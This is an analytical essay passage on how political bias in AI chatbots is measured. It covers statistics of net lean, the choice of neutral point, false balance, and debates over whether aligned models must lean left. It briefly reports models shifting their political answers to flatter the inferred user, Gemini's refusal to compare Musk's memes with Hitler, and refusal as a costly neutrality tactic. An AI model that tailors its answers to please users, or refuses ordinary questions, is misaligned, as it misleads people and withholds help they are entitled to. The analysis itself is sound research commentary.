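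Outsiders can check a company's test if the company publishes its materials. After Anthropic did so, researchers at the Center for AI Safety ran the test themselves and gave Claude Opus 4.7 a lower score than Anthropic had. *Clash of Languages* adapted the procedure for 16 languages and used a Google model as the grader because, of three candidates, it showed the least bias towards its own answers.

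Open materials also help when a company disputes an unfavourable result. OpenAI told the *Post* that it could not replicate the newspaper's findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Because the *Post* had published its prompt and code, the independent replicator was able to repeat the test under the original conditions and got similar figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude.

There is evidence that models do not always favour their makers' products. Grok writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues had Grok and three other models grade articles about 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias, all four rated Grokipedia as more biased. Grok's ratings had the smallest gap, at 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.24 for Claude's. Grok may have graded its own writing leniently,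 or it may grade all articles more mildly. In the *Post*'s test, an OpenAI model confirmed the labels that showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most one-sided.

Even if a company publishes its prompts and grading instructions and uses outside graders, it still chooses the questions and can train its models on them. An outside evaluator can address both problems by applying the published grading instructions to new questions and keeping those questions private until the results are out. Hall suggests that companies regularly survey small groups of users to keep the graders in line with public opinion, since repeating a survey of 10,000 people for every new model would cost too much.

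## From graded answers to a claim about a model

After graders have labelled every answer, an evaluator can calculate the net lean, which is the share labelled left minus the share labelled right. If 30% of answers lean left, 20% lean right and 50% do neither, the net lean is 10 points to the left. This result alone doesn't establish that the model leans left, because that claim covers all the political questions people might ask and the evaluator asked only some of them.

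The evaluator should publish the shares of answers that leaned left, leaned right and showed no clear lean alongside the net lean, because different results can produce the same net lean. The net lean would be 10 points to the left if 10% of answers leaned left and 90% showed no clear lean, or if 55% leaned left and 45% leaned right.

### How many questions a small lean requires

The three shares also determine how precise the net lean is. Score each left-leaning answer +1, each right-leaning answer −1 and every other answer 0. The average score is the net lean, and the variance, which measures how widely single answers spread around that average, is:

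variance per answer = L + R − (L − R)² = 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.49

The standard error of the net lean over n independent questions is √(0.49 / n). This is the typical gap between the measured net lean and the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. With 30 questions, as in *The Washington Post*'s test, it is about 13 points, so the 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) is about 25 points. A measured lean of 10 points to the left is compatible with any true lean from 15 points right to 35 points left, including no lean at all.

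It takes about 190 questions to bring the margin down to 10 points:

0.49 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 188

Even 190 questions are too few to find a 10-point lean reliably. By chance, about half of such tests would measure less than 10 points and so fail to rule out zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the lean, the evaluator needs about 385 questions:

0.49 × ((1.96 + 0.842) / 0.10)² ≈ 385

These numbers depend heavily on the shares, even when the net lean stays at 10 points:

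| Left / right / neither | Standard error with 30 questions | Questions for a 10-point margin | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 0% / 90% | 5.5 points | 35 | 71 |
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 13 points | 190 | 385 |
| 55% / 45% / 0% | 18 points | 380 | 777 |

A small test can therefore miss a real but subtle bias. With the shares in the middle row, an evaluator who asks 30 questions would detect the lean only about one time in eight. Evaluators who did detect it would overestimate it, because with 30 questions a measured lean has to reach about 25 points to be distinguishable from zero. Repeated small tests of one model could thus produce a few reports that overstate the lean and many that wrongly report none.

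A model's average score is weaker evidence of a lean when its scores vary widely. Across the 20 scenarios in *PoliticsBench*, Grok averaged 7.8 points right of centre, but its scores had a standard deviation of 30.8, nearly four times that of most other models. A model with no lean and the same spread would average at least 7.8 points from zero, in either direction, about 27% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a lean of this size in Grok would require roughly 120 scenarios, though 20 would be plenty for a model with a more typical spread.

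The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions the evaluator asked. If a grader places every text too far left, grading 30,000 answers instead of 30 won't reduce that error.

### Why five repeats are not five questions

An evaluator might hope to reach 150 answers by asking 30 questions five times each. But if a model argues against the death penalty once, it will probably do so the next four times, so the repeats add little information about its answers on taxes or immigration. The number of independent questions that the answers are worth is roughly:

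effective number = all answers / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of times the evaluator asks each question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.8, the 150 answers provide as much information as 150 / 4.2, or about 36, independent questions asked once each. Even a thousand repeats of each question would provide as much information as fewer than 38.

Rewording a question usually does not change a model's stance. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, most of them international, using three wordings for each. In 174 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same stance in all three wordings. The main exception was Kashmir, where eight of the nine models took the opposite side, or no clear side, in at least one wording.

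Asking a question repeatedly still shows whether a model answers it consistently. When the *Post* did this, Schaul reports, the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed relatively stable over five rounds. The newspaper's result is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual round of answers, but 30 other questions might have produced a different result.

Different questions can also overlap. Ten questions about abortion give more information about a model's lean than one question asked ten times, but less than ten questions on separate subjects. An evaluator can allow for this by calculating the margin of error from the differences between topics rather than between answers.

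### Opposite leans and the choice of topics

A model can lean left on some topics and right on others, and an average shows only the net lean. In 2025 *The New York Times* put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If 55 answers in 100 moved one point right and 33 moved one point left, the average would move only 0.22 points to the right, although 88 answers had changed.

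Models with nearly the same average score can differ in how extreme their answers are, and the spread of the scores gives some indication of this. On a scale from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left), Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* gave Grok 4 an average of 0.655 and Claude Opus 4 an average of 0.646, but Grok's scores had a spread of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for Claude's. A model with Grok's average that scored only 0s and 1s would have a spread of 0.475, so many of Grok's answers must have been close to one end or the other.

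Bruinsma and colleagues compared models issue by issue instead of using an average. They correlated each model's positions on 107 Swedish proposals with those of the other five. Grok had the lowest average correlation, at 0.63, while Claude's was 0.82. Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), lists migration, crime and gender as the issues on which Grok stood apart.

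When a model's lean differs between topics, the evaluator's choice of topics can decide the overall result. Suppose a model leans 40 points left on social questions and 20 points right on economic ones:

| Social questions | Economic questions | Net lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 points left |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 points right |

A lopsided list can even produce a lean in a model whose answers don't depend on politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote in 48 Swiss referendums, and Grok voted yes in only three. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote, so it seems to have had a habit of voting no rather than a preference for either side. The list had 23 progressive proposals and 17 conservative ones. A model that rejected all 40 would get a net lean of (23 − 17)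 / 40, or 15 points to the right. If the two numbers were reversed, the same model would lean 15 points to the left.

There is no single correct set of weights. Weighting every topic equally shows how a model treats the range of disputes. Weighting topics by how much voters care about them shows where a lean would matter most politically, and weighting them by how often people ask shows what users usually get. Removing a question gives it a weight of zero. In the independent replication of the *Post*'s test, this step alone more than halved GPT-5.5's left-only share. An evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing any answers and publish the results for each topic, so that readers can apply their own weights.

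### A score that rewards consistency

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tried to include consistency in the score itself. They gave 43 models multiple-choice questions on presidential elections, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better, and repeated each question ten times. They coded the answers as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral and calculated a directional score, which is the net lean with party labels:

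D = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

They then calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the three labels:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three shares. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign.) H is 0 if every answer has the same label and log₂ 3, about 1.58, if the answers are split evenly. The final score is:

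weighted score = D × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

It runs from −1 (always Republican) to +1 (always Democratic). For questions with only two options, the researchers divided by log₂ 2 instead.

This formula reduces a subtle lean to almost zero. If 30% of answers lean left, 20% lean right and 50% do neither, H is 1.49 and the net lean falls from 0.10 to 0.006. The table shows the formula's results for the *Post*'s data, counting Democratic as left and Republican as right, along with the 95% margin for 30 questions.

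| Model | Net lean, in points | 95% margin, in points | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77 left | 18 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 left | 22 | 0.19 |
| Arya | 47 left | 20 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 left | 18 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 left | 9 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 left | 31 | 0.001 |

Gemini scores much higher than Grok only because it gave both sides consistently. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero, such as Grok's, can reflect either neutrality or inconsistency. If an evaluator pools answers on many topics, as in the table, a model that always leans left on abortion and right on immigration also scores as if it answered at random.

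Another problem is that the researchers had no label for neutral scores. They called models from −0.4 up to 0 "Center-Right", those from 0 to 0.4 "Center-Left" and those above 0.4 "Left-Leaning". A model that scored exactly 0 would be "Center-Left", the same label as GPT-5.5, which scored 0.35. Of the 41 models with valid scores, 12 were "Center-Right", 19 "Center-Left" and 10 "Left-Leaning". The finding that most models lean at least slightly left therefore includes any that scored zero or barely above it.

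Missing answers add to the uncertainty. The models gave a valid response only 66% of the time on average, and closed models only 45%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.00 because all its valid answers were pro-Democratic, but a model can reach that score even if it declines many questions. Publishing the three shares and the refusal rate, with consistency as a separate figure, is simpler.

### The range of views a model will argue for

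Both scores describe where a model's answers fall, but not how far from there the model will go when a user asks. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measures this using the Overton window, the range of political positions that a society considers acceptable to express. The paper applies the idea to the positions that a model will express.

The researchers had each model write an essay on each of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. To find the model's limits, they also assigned it eight extreme roles that surround the compass, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian". GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the proposition, and these ratings gave the model a position on the compass for each role. The researchers used these positions to draw the model's window and calculated the percentage of the compass it covered. On 248 essays that both researchers had also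 judged, the automated ratings had a kappa of 0.81.

Two models with almost the same default position could have very different windows. GPT-4 was at −0.6 on the economic axis and −0.5 on the social one, and DeepSeek V2 was at −0.7 and 0.1, so both default positions would look centrist. But GPT-4's window covered 45% of the compass, while DeepSeek V2's covered 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window, at 67%, and its default position was well to the libertarian left.

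Most of the models could write essays arguing for strongly libertarian-left positions, but most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or the right, or for positions that combined free markets with social liberty. A user who wanted the strongest case for low taxes and legal drugs might therefore get a weaker version, even from a model whose net lean was zero.

A gap in the window does not show why the model stays out of that region. The model may refuse to take the position, play the role badly or misunderstand what, say, a right-wing libertarian believes. The window's area does not show which views are missing or how good the essays are. Newer models have also replaced nearly all of those in the study. A wider window is not always better, because developers may have good reasons to keep a model away from some extremes.

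### Grok 4.3 on different tests

According to Mediaite's figures for the *Post*'s test, Grok 4.3's small left lean came from 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. If one of the left-only answers had been right-only, the result would have been a tie. The margin of error was 31 points, so the true lean on similar questions could be anywhere from 24 points right to 37 points left.

The Decoder takes Grok's solely right-leaning position on transgender rights as a sign that someone deliberately adjusted the model on certain topics, which is plausible but unproven. Such an adjustment would leave a model leaning left on many subjects and firmly right on a few that its owner cares about, a pattern that an average hides.

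When researchers made models choose between pairs of US policy proposals, Grok 4.3 scored on the right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* places it at +3.0 on an axis where the former Democratic congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard scores −1.0 and the Republican Mitt Romney scores +9.5. GPT-5.5 scores −8.0, near Joe Biden at −9.4.

The type of task also matters. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which compares two ways of writing test prompts, Grok 4.3 stayed neutral on Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel when the question was neutral. It also largely resisted pro-US or pro-Israel framings when the user wasn't asking for help with writing. But when the user was, it went along with such framings much more than GPT-5.4 mini did.

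These results can all be correct. The *Post*'s test recorded which arguments Grok included when it had 30 words, and the policy test recorded which option it picked when it had to choose. The topics also differed, and the *Post*'s result is imprecise enough to be compatible with a moderate right lean. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Grok 4.3 often takes sides, and that the side it takes depends on the topic and the task. Both tests found a clear left lean in GPT-5.5, so that conclusion does not depend on which test is used.

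Results for other versions of Grok are mixed, so they do not settle the question. Respondents in the 2025 public survey saw a left slant in xAI's earlier models, while Grok 4.7 mostly picked Republicans in Convovo's election test. A claim about lean should name the exact model version and the test.

### Rates in tests and in ordinary use

A test measures how a model answers questions that the evaluator chose because they were political. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias has a much larger denominator: every answer in its sample of real traffic, including recipes, computer code and homework help. If all the biased answers are political ones, then:

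bias rate in all answers = share of answers that are political × bias rate in political answers

A very low overall rate can therefore come from a fair model or from users who seldom ask about politics. OpenAI attributes its low rate to both. If emotionally charged political questions made up 0.05% of traffic and accounted for all the biased answers, up to 20% of the replies to them could be biased without the overall rate exceeding OpenAI's figure.

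OpenAI's test scores, such as 0.107 for GPT-4o, cannot be compared directly with the 0.01%, because the scores measure how biased the answers are on average and the 0.01% is the share of answers that show any bias. Charged questions also make up two-fifths of the test's prompts, a far larger share than in ordinary use. A model that scored 0.02 on neutral questions, 0.04 on slightly slanted ones and 0.20 on charged ones would average 0.10 on OpenAI's mix of prompts. If 90% of real political questions were neutral, 8% slightly slanted and 2% charged, the same model would average about 0.025 on them.

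If an evaluator checks n answers and finds no bias, the true rate of bias could still be as high as about 3 / n. Supporting a claim of less than 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 answers, all found to be unbiased. If 0.5% of those answers concerned elections, the sample would contain only about 150 election answers, fewer than the 190 needed for a 10-point margin on net lean. OpenAI did not publish how many answers it sampled or how many of them were political.

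A buyer comparing models on political questions needs the test rate, while someone estimating the effect on the public needs to multiply the rate in use by the number of answers. At a rate in use of 0.01%, up to 100,000 of every billion answers would show signs of bias.

The rate in actual use can also rise if people change how they ask. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to pick a candidate in Convovo's test, but Сизов (2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*) reports that Tapan Parikh later got recommendations from both with simple prompts, and that these largely matched the earlier results. The count also has a gap for news requests, because chatbots often answer them by searching the web, which OpenAI's evaluation left out. Schaul cites a March 2026 survey in which few Americans used AI to understand politics directly, but nearly half used it at least occasionally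 for news.

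## What counts as the neutral point

A net lean is a distance from a neutral point, which the evaluator has to choose. The candidates include at least these six: the midpoint between the parties, median public opinion, an answer that readers on both sides accept as fair, expert consensus, equal treatment of mirror-image requests, and the recommendation of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to study an issue.

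The choice can change the label on an answer. Suppose an American asks a chatbot about climate change, tariffs and abortion and gets these invented answers:

- "Yes, human activity is warming the climate."
- "On the whole, broad tariffs damage the economy of the country that imposes them."
- "Abortion should be legal in most cases."

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to agree with each of them. The table shows how an evaluator would label the answers under each standard.

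| Neutral point | Climate | Tariffs | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | Left | Left | Left |
| Median public opinion | No clear lean, if most people agree | No clear lean | No clear lean, if most people agree |
| Approval from both sides | Left, if mainly Democrats approve | Left, if mainly Democrats approve | Left, if mainly Democrats approve |
| Expert consensus | No clear lean | No clear lean | No verdict |
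| Mirror-image requests | No verdict without a matching answer | No verdict without a matching answer | No verdict without a matching answer |
| Citizens' assembly | Depends on the assembly | Depends on the assembly | No clear lean by the vote of Ireland's assembly |

The climate question is factual. Economists largely agree on tariffs, while the parties have changed their positions. Abortion is mainly a question of values. None of the six standards works well for all three questions.

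### The parties and the public

An evaluator can find the midpoint between the parties' positions from their platforms and votes, without judging who is right. That makes it attractive to a government buyer or a regulator. But the midpoint, like any compromise, is also a policy. On abortion, it might be a limit in mid-pregnancy, which both parties could reject. On a factual question, it can be false. One party can also shift the midpoint alone. If one party moves 20 points away from the other on an issue, the midpoint moves 10 points, and an unchanged chatbot will score 10 points closer to the party that did not move.

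Median public opinion is a more democratic neutral point, because a chatbot serves all kinds of voters, not just party leaders. On tariffs, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans wanted lower ones, 24% wanted to keep them the same and 13% wanted higher ones. Among people who chose one of these options, 56% wanted lower tariffs. An answer that recommends leaving tariffs alone is therefore on the protectionist side of the median, even though it may sound moderate.

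Real votes avoid some of the problems of polls, which is why *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared models with the results of Swiss referendums. But eight of the 48 referendums had margins of under three points, so a slightly different turnout could have reversed those results. A majority can also be wrong about a fact. On questions of value, treating the majority view as neutral makes every minority view a lean, however many people hold it.

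### What both sides accept as fair

People who disagree about abortion may still agree on whether an answer about it is good. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, base their definition of neutrality on this possibility. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval, from 0 to 1, on each side of the issue. The evaluator first discards any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one among them with the smallest approval gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

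Suppose the two sides score three answers 0.50/0.50, 0.66/0.64 and 0.80/0.55. The evaluator discards the first because both sides prefer either of the others. Of the remaining two, the second counts as neutral because its scores are closer together. Under this rule, a refusal that both sides dislike equally does not count as neutral if both prefer another answer.

The researchers tested the definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed issues, using questions from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to angry. Five models gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval.

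| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues, and each side rated it only 0.06 lower than an answer arguing its own case. Grok's default answers had almost no average lean, but both sides liked them less than the balanced ones, and they reached the frontier on only one issue. A test of net lean alone would not have shown these shortcomings.

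Approval was fairly mild at 0.68, on a scale where 0.50 is the middle option and 0.75 means "agree". Abortion was the hardest topic for the balanced answer, with conservatives' approval 26% lower than for an answer arguing their side. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to people disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who sees a question this way will not accept a balanced answer as neutral.

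Approval is also a poor guide to facts. The researchers chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that the need to satisfy opponents would encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this. On climate change, the answer that both sides approve of most equally might be one vague enough to satisfy people who reject the evidence.

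### Experts, mirror images and assemblies

Expert consensus is the natural standard for questions that experts can judge from evidence. The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) reports that economists at its October 2025 conference broadly agreed that US tariff policy would damage the American economy and disagreed mainly about how much. Economists can estimate what a tariff costs, but they have no special authority on how much a country should pay to preserve a steel town. Similarly, no profession can settle when a fetus acquires a right to life.

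Expert findings do not have to split evenly between left and right, and an uneven split shifts the neutral point. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected 878 findings from leading economics and finance journals on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict different results. One such question is whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. The published result matched the interventionist prediction in 57.7% of cases and the free-market prediction in the other 42.3%. When 20 models predicted the results, 59.5% of the predictions that matched either side were interventionist.

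The models had a net lean of 19 points towards intervention relative to an even split. The published findings themselves had a net lean of 15.4 points, so the models' lean relative to them was only 3.6 points.

The models were also right more often when the evidence favoured intervention (70.3%) than when it favoured the market (59.8%), and this held for 17 of the 20. Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as ideological bias, but a model without that bias could also produce a gap. A model that guessed "intervention" at random 57.7% of the time, matching the overall split, would get 57.7% of the interventionist findings right and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of 15.4 points. The gap also varied by subject, from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade, so the results show little sign of such a bias on tariffs.

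Tests with paired prompts compare a chatbot's responses to mirror-image requests, which avoids the question of who is right. This works well for abortion, where a good debating coach could write a strong speech for either side. It is a poor fit for climate change, because a chatbot cannot write equally strong and accurate essays for and against the claim that human activity warms the climate. To treat both sides equally, it would have to weaken the true essay or embellish the false one.

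*Clash of Languages* used a related standard, placing each model's supposedly neutral text between the texts it wrote for and against a proposal. According to the paper, this measures position, not correctness. The midpoint also differs between models. If a model writes a passionate case for legal abortion and a timid one against it, its midpoint already favours legal abortion.

A citizens' assembly can show what ordinary people think after hearing experts and advocates and debating one another. In April 2017, 64% of Ireland's assembly voted for access to abortion on request, The University Times (2017) reported. Voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum the following year. The assembly was not far from public opinion, since Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* cites a poll in which only 16% wanted to keep the ban as it was.

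The losing side still did not accept the assembly as neutral. The Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" that had "abandoned even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. A chatbot that repeated the assembly's recommendation would be taking a side, even if well-informed citizens had chosen it.

Assemblies have never considered most political questions, and choosing members by lottery does not guarantee a fair sample. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that organisers usually draw members from people who have opted in. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a student assembly on campus climate policy that had too few members from groups less likely to prioritise sustainability.

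Oregon's version may be more useful for judging chatbots. Small panels of citizens there study a ballot measure and write a statement explaining the options to voters, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). An evaluator could use the statement to check whether an answer includes what informed citizens thought voters should know, without treating any recommendation as the neutral position.

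### Accuracy, preference and false balance

A "left" label on the climate answer shows only that one party's supporters are more likely to accept a correct statement. Counting that label as a fault would reward the developer for making the chatbot less accurate. The same label on the abortion answer describes a preference, because no evidence could show that the answer is correct.

The tariff answer is harder to classify because people easily move from the finding to a policy recommendation. "Tariffs damage the economy" reports the view of most economists. "The government should therefore abolish them" adds a preference, since a voter might accept the damage in exchange for national security or factory jobs. A grader should check the finding for accuracy and label only the recommendation for lean. Questions about abortion also involve facts, such as how late in pregnancy most abortions take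 place, and those facts need the same separate check for accuracy.

False balance, which means giving equal weight to claims with unequal evidence, favours the side with the weaker evidence. If a chatbot gives three paragraphs to scientists who attribute warming to human activity and three to those who do not, readers will probably conclude that scientists are evenly divided. This helps the right, even though a grader who measured only the space given to each side would find no lean. Most economists reject the claim that rent control increases the supply of housing, so giving that claim equal weight would help the left.

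*AI's Political Architecture* gives an extreme example from February 2024, when Google's Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. The essay also discusses the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics claimed that it led networks to avoid those issues. Rewarding chatbots for showing no lean could likewise lead them to avoid controversial topics.

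Accurate answers can still lean left or right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot, each limited to its own set of web sources. Both labelled most headlines correctly, though the right-wing bot was slightly less accurate. A model can also correct errors unevenly. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model tended to reject claims about the AfD, a far-right German party, even on subjects it knew little about. The model's knowledge cannot explain those rejections, which suggest an unequal burden of proof.

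*Position* (2026), a paper that opposes training AI on the average of people's preferences, proposes combining standards. Every answer would have to be accurate and honest, and within that limit a model could reflect the range of legitimate views on how to weigh competing values. Under this approach, a chatbot would state plainly that human activity warms the climate, report what economists have found about tariffs while leaving the policy question open, and present both sides on abortion. Using different neutral points for different questions is sensible, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and political opponents often disagree about that.

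### When the parties move

A chatbot's answer can stay the same for years and still change from right-leaning to left-leaning because the parties' positions have changed. Republicans historically supported open markets, as the German Marshall Fund's *Do Americans Like Trade?* notes, but have become more sceptical of trade agreements, while Democrats now tend to be more supportive. In a poll reported by Reason (2026), 87% of Democrats said tariffs hurt the economy and 66% of Republicans said they help it. Gresser (2026) compares a 2015 poll, in which 51% of Democrats favoured a Pacific trade agreement, with a 2026 poll, in which 81% favoured free trade agreements. The questions differ, so the 30-point rise is only a rough measure of how much Democrats' views changed.

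Suppose an evaluator scores support for free trade from 0 to 100 and labels a chatbot by the party whose side of the midpoint it is on. These scores are invented:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Midpoint | Chatbot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 | 70 | 60 | 68 | Right |
| Later | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 | Left |

The label has reversed because the parties have swapped positions, while the chatbot and the midpoint have stayed the same. Economists' views have changed much less than the parties' have. The Clark Center describes the concerns economists raised in 2025 as largely the same as those in its 2018 poll.

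Party supporters can change their views quickly. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Trump’s handling of trade and tariffs* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who thought Canada benefited more than the United States from their trade fell from 46% to 36% in one year. Evaluators who track a model over time should therefore record the date of the party positions they use, and keep old answers so they can grade them again against the new positions. If last year's answers now also come out as left-leaning, the parties' positions have changed and the model may have stayed the same.

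### Truthfulness training and the left lean

If the facts favoured the left overall, training a model to be truthful would make it lean left. An experiment in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) seemed to support this. It used reward models, which score text so that a language model in training can learn to write what scores well. The researchers trained small reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as answers to science questions and facts from Wikipedia. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair containing a left-wing and a right-wing position on the same topic.

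The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size. Fulay and colleagues checked two simple explanations. The first was political content in the collections, which they found in about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and removed before training. The second was that false statements and right-wing ones shared a style, which they tested by training a simple model on short sequences of words. A shared style could explain the lean for only one of the four collections, so the cause remained unknown.

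The result does not show that left-wing statements are truer. Most of the statements expressed policy preferences, which are neither true nor false, so their scores must have reflected something besides truth. The truth-trained models preferred the left's statements on climate and labour unions but the right's on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have argued one side's case better. The experiment tested only reward models, not what a chatbot trained with them would write.

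Later work points to the text that models learn from first as a possible source of their lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces reward models' values to this early stage of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training data of three families of open models. This imbalance could explain the lean without assuming that left-leaning views are correct, though the finding does not prove that the documents caused it.

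### Whether aligned models must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes a stronger claim, that a properly trained model cannot avoid leaning left. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers align models, meaning that they train them to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means preventing hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are priorities of the left. Developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
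3. Honesty means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
4. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left.
5. Researchers who treat this lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

The second premise has some support. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank five moral principles, and all seven put care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. But conservatives also value care and fairness, and people on both sides want to prevent harm. Opponents of abortion regard the death of the fetus as a grave harm, while supporters of abortion rights point to the harm of forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy. The principle "avoid harm" favours a side only after someone has decided which harms count. Developers also chose to leave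 loyalty and authority out of current guidelines, and they could change that.

The third premise is true of some facts but not all. Honesty also requires a model to report evidence that suits the right. The models that Lee and colleagues tested made more mistakes on findings that supported markets, so a more accurate model would give more pro-market answers to those questions. Rejecting false claims about vaccines also doesn't commit a model to higher taxes or fewer border controls. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness increases the left lean, probably because models accept the scientific consensus on issues such as climate. But Fulay and colleagues had removed the political content that they found in their training data, including climate questions, and could not explain the lean.

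The conclusion that a lean is inevitable also has a counterexample. Neuman and colleagues used their own estimates of a typical American's views as the neutral point and found no measurable lean in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that using the midpoints of the scales instead would barely change the results. A newer Gemini model almost always gave both sides in *The Washington Post*'s test. If Gemini is aligned, then an aligned model can show little or no lean on such tests.

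Models also adjust their lean to the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the prompt described the user as a conservative Republican. The models furthest left moved the most. The paper takes this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology, but the models furthest left also had more room to move right.

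Hagendorff responds to the demand for balance by arguing that real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. This argument is somewhat persuasive when one side wants a chatbot to insult a minority, but much less so when the question is how high tariffs should be, because presenting both sides does no obvious harm.

The fifth step is mistaken because measuring a lean is not the same as condemning it. Neuman and colleagues distinguish bias, meaning distorted or prejudiced judgment, from an honest difference in principles. They regard the models' liberal tilt as a difference in principles, and suggest that it may echo the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Stray and colleagues cite the same thought experiment to defend equal approval from both sides, so a philosophical appeal to impartiality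 does not settle where zero should be.

### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no standard can be completely neutral. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political views reject, and a moderate position is still a political position. Silence favours the stronger side. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion where it is illegal leaves the ban unchallenged. An evaluator also cannot verify neutrality directly, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Neutrality is technically difficult too, because people choose the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

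This argument shows that no answer is neutral by every standard at once. It does not prevent an evaluator from stating one standard and measuring how far an answer is from it. Fisher and her coauthors accept this, because they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
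| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and one-sided refusals create a bias |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | The choice of facts can favour a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims may gain credibility |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The biased content still reaches the user |
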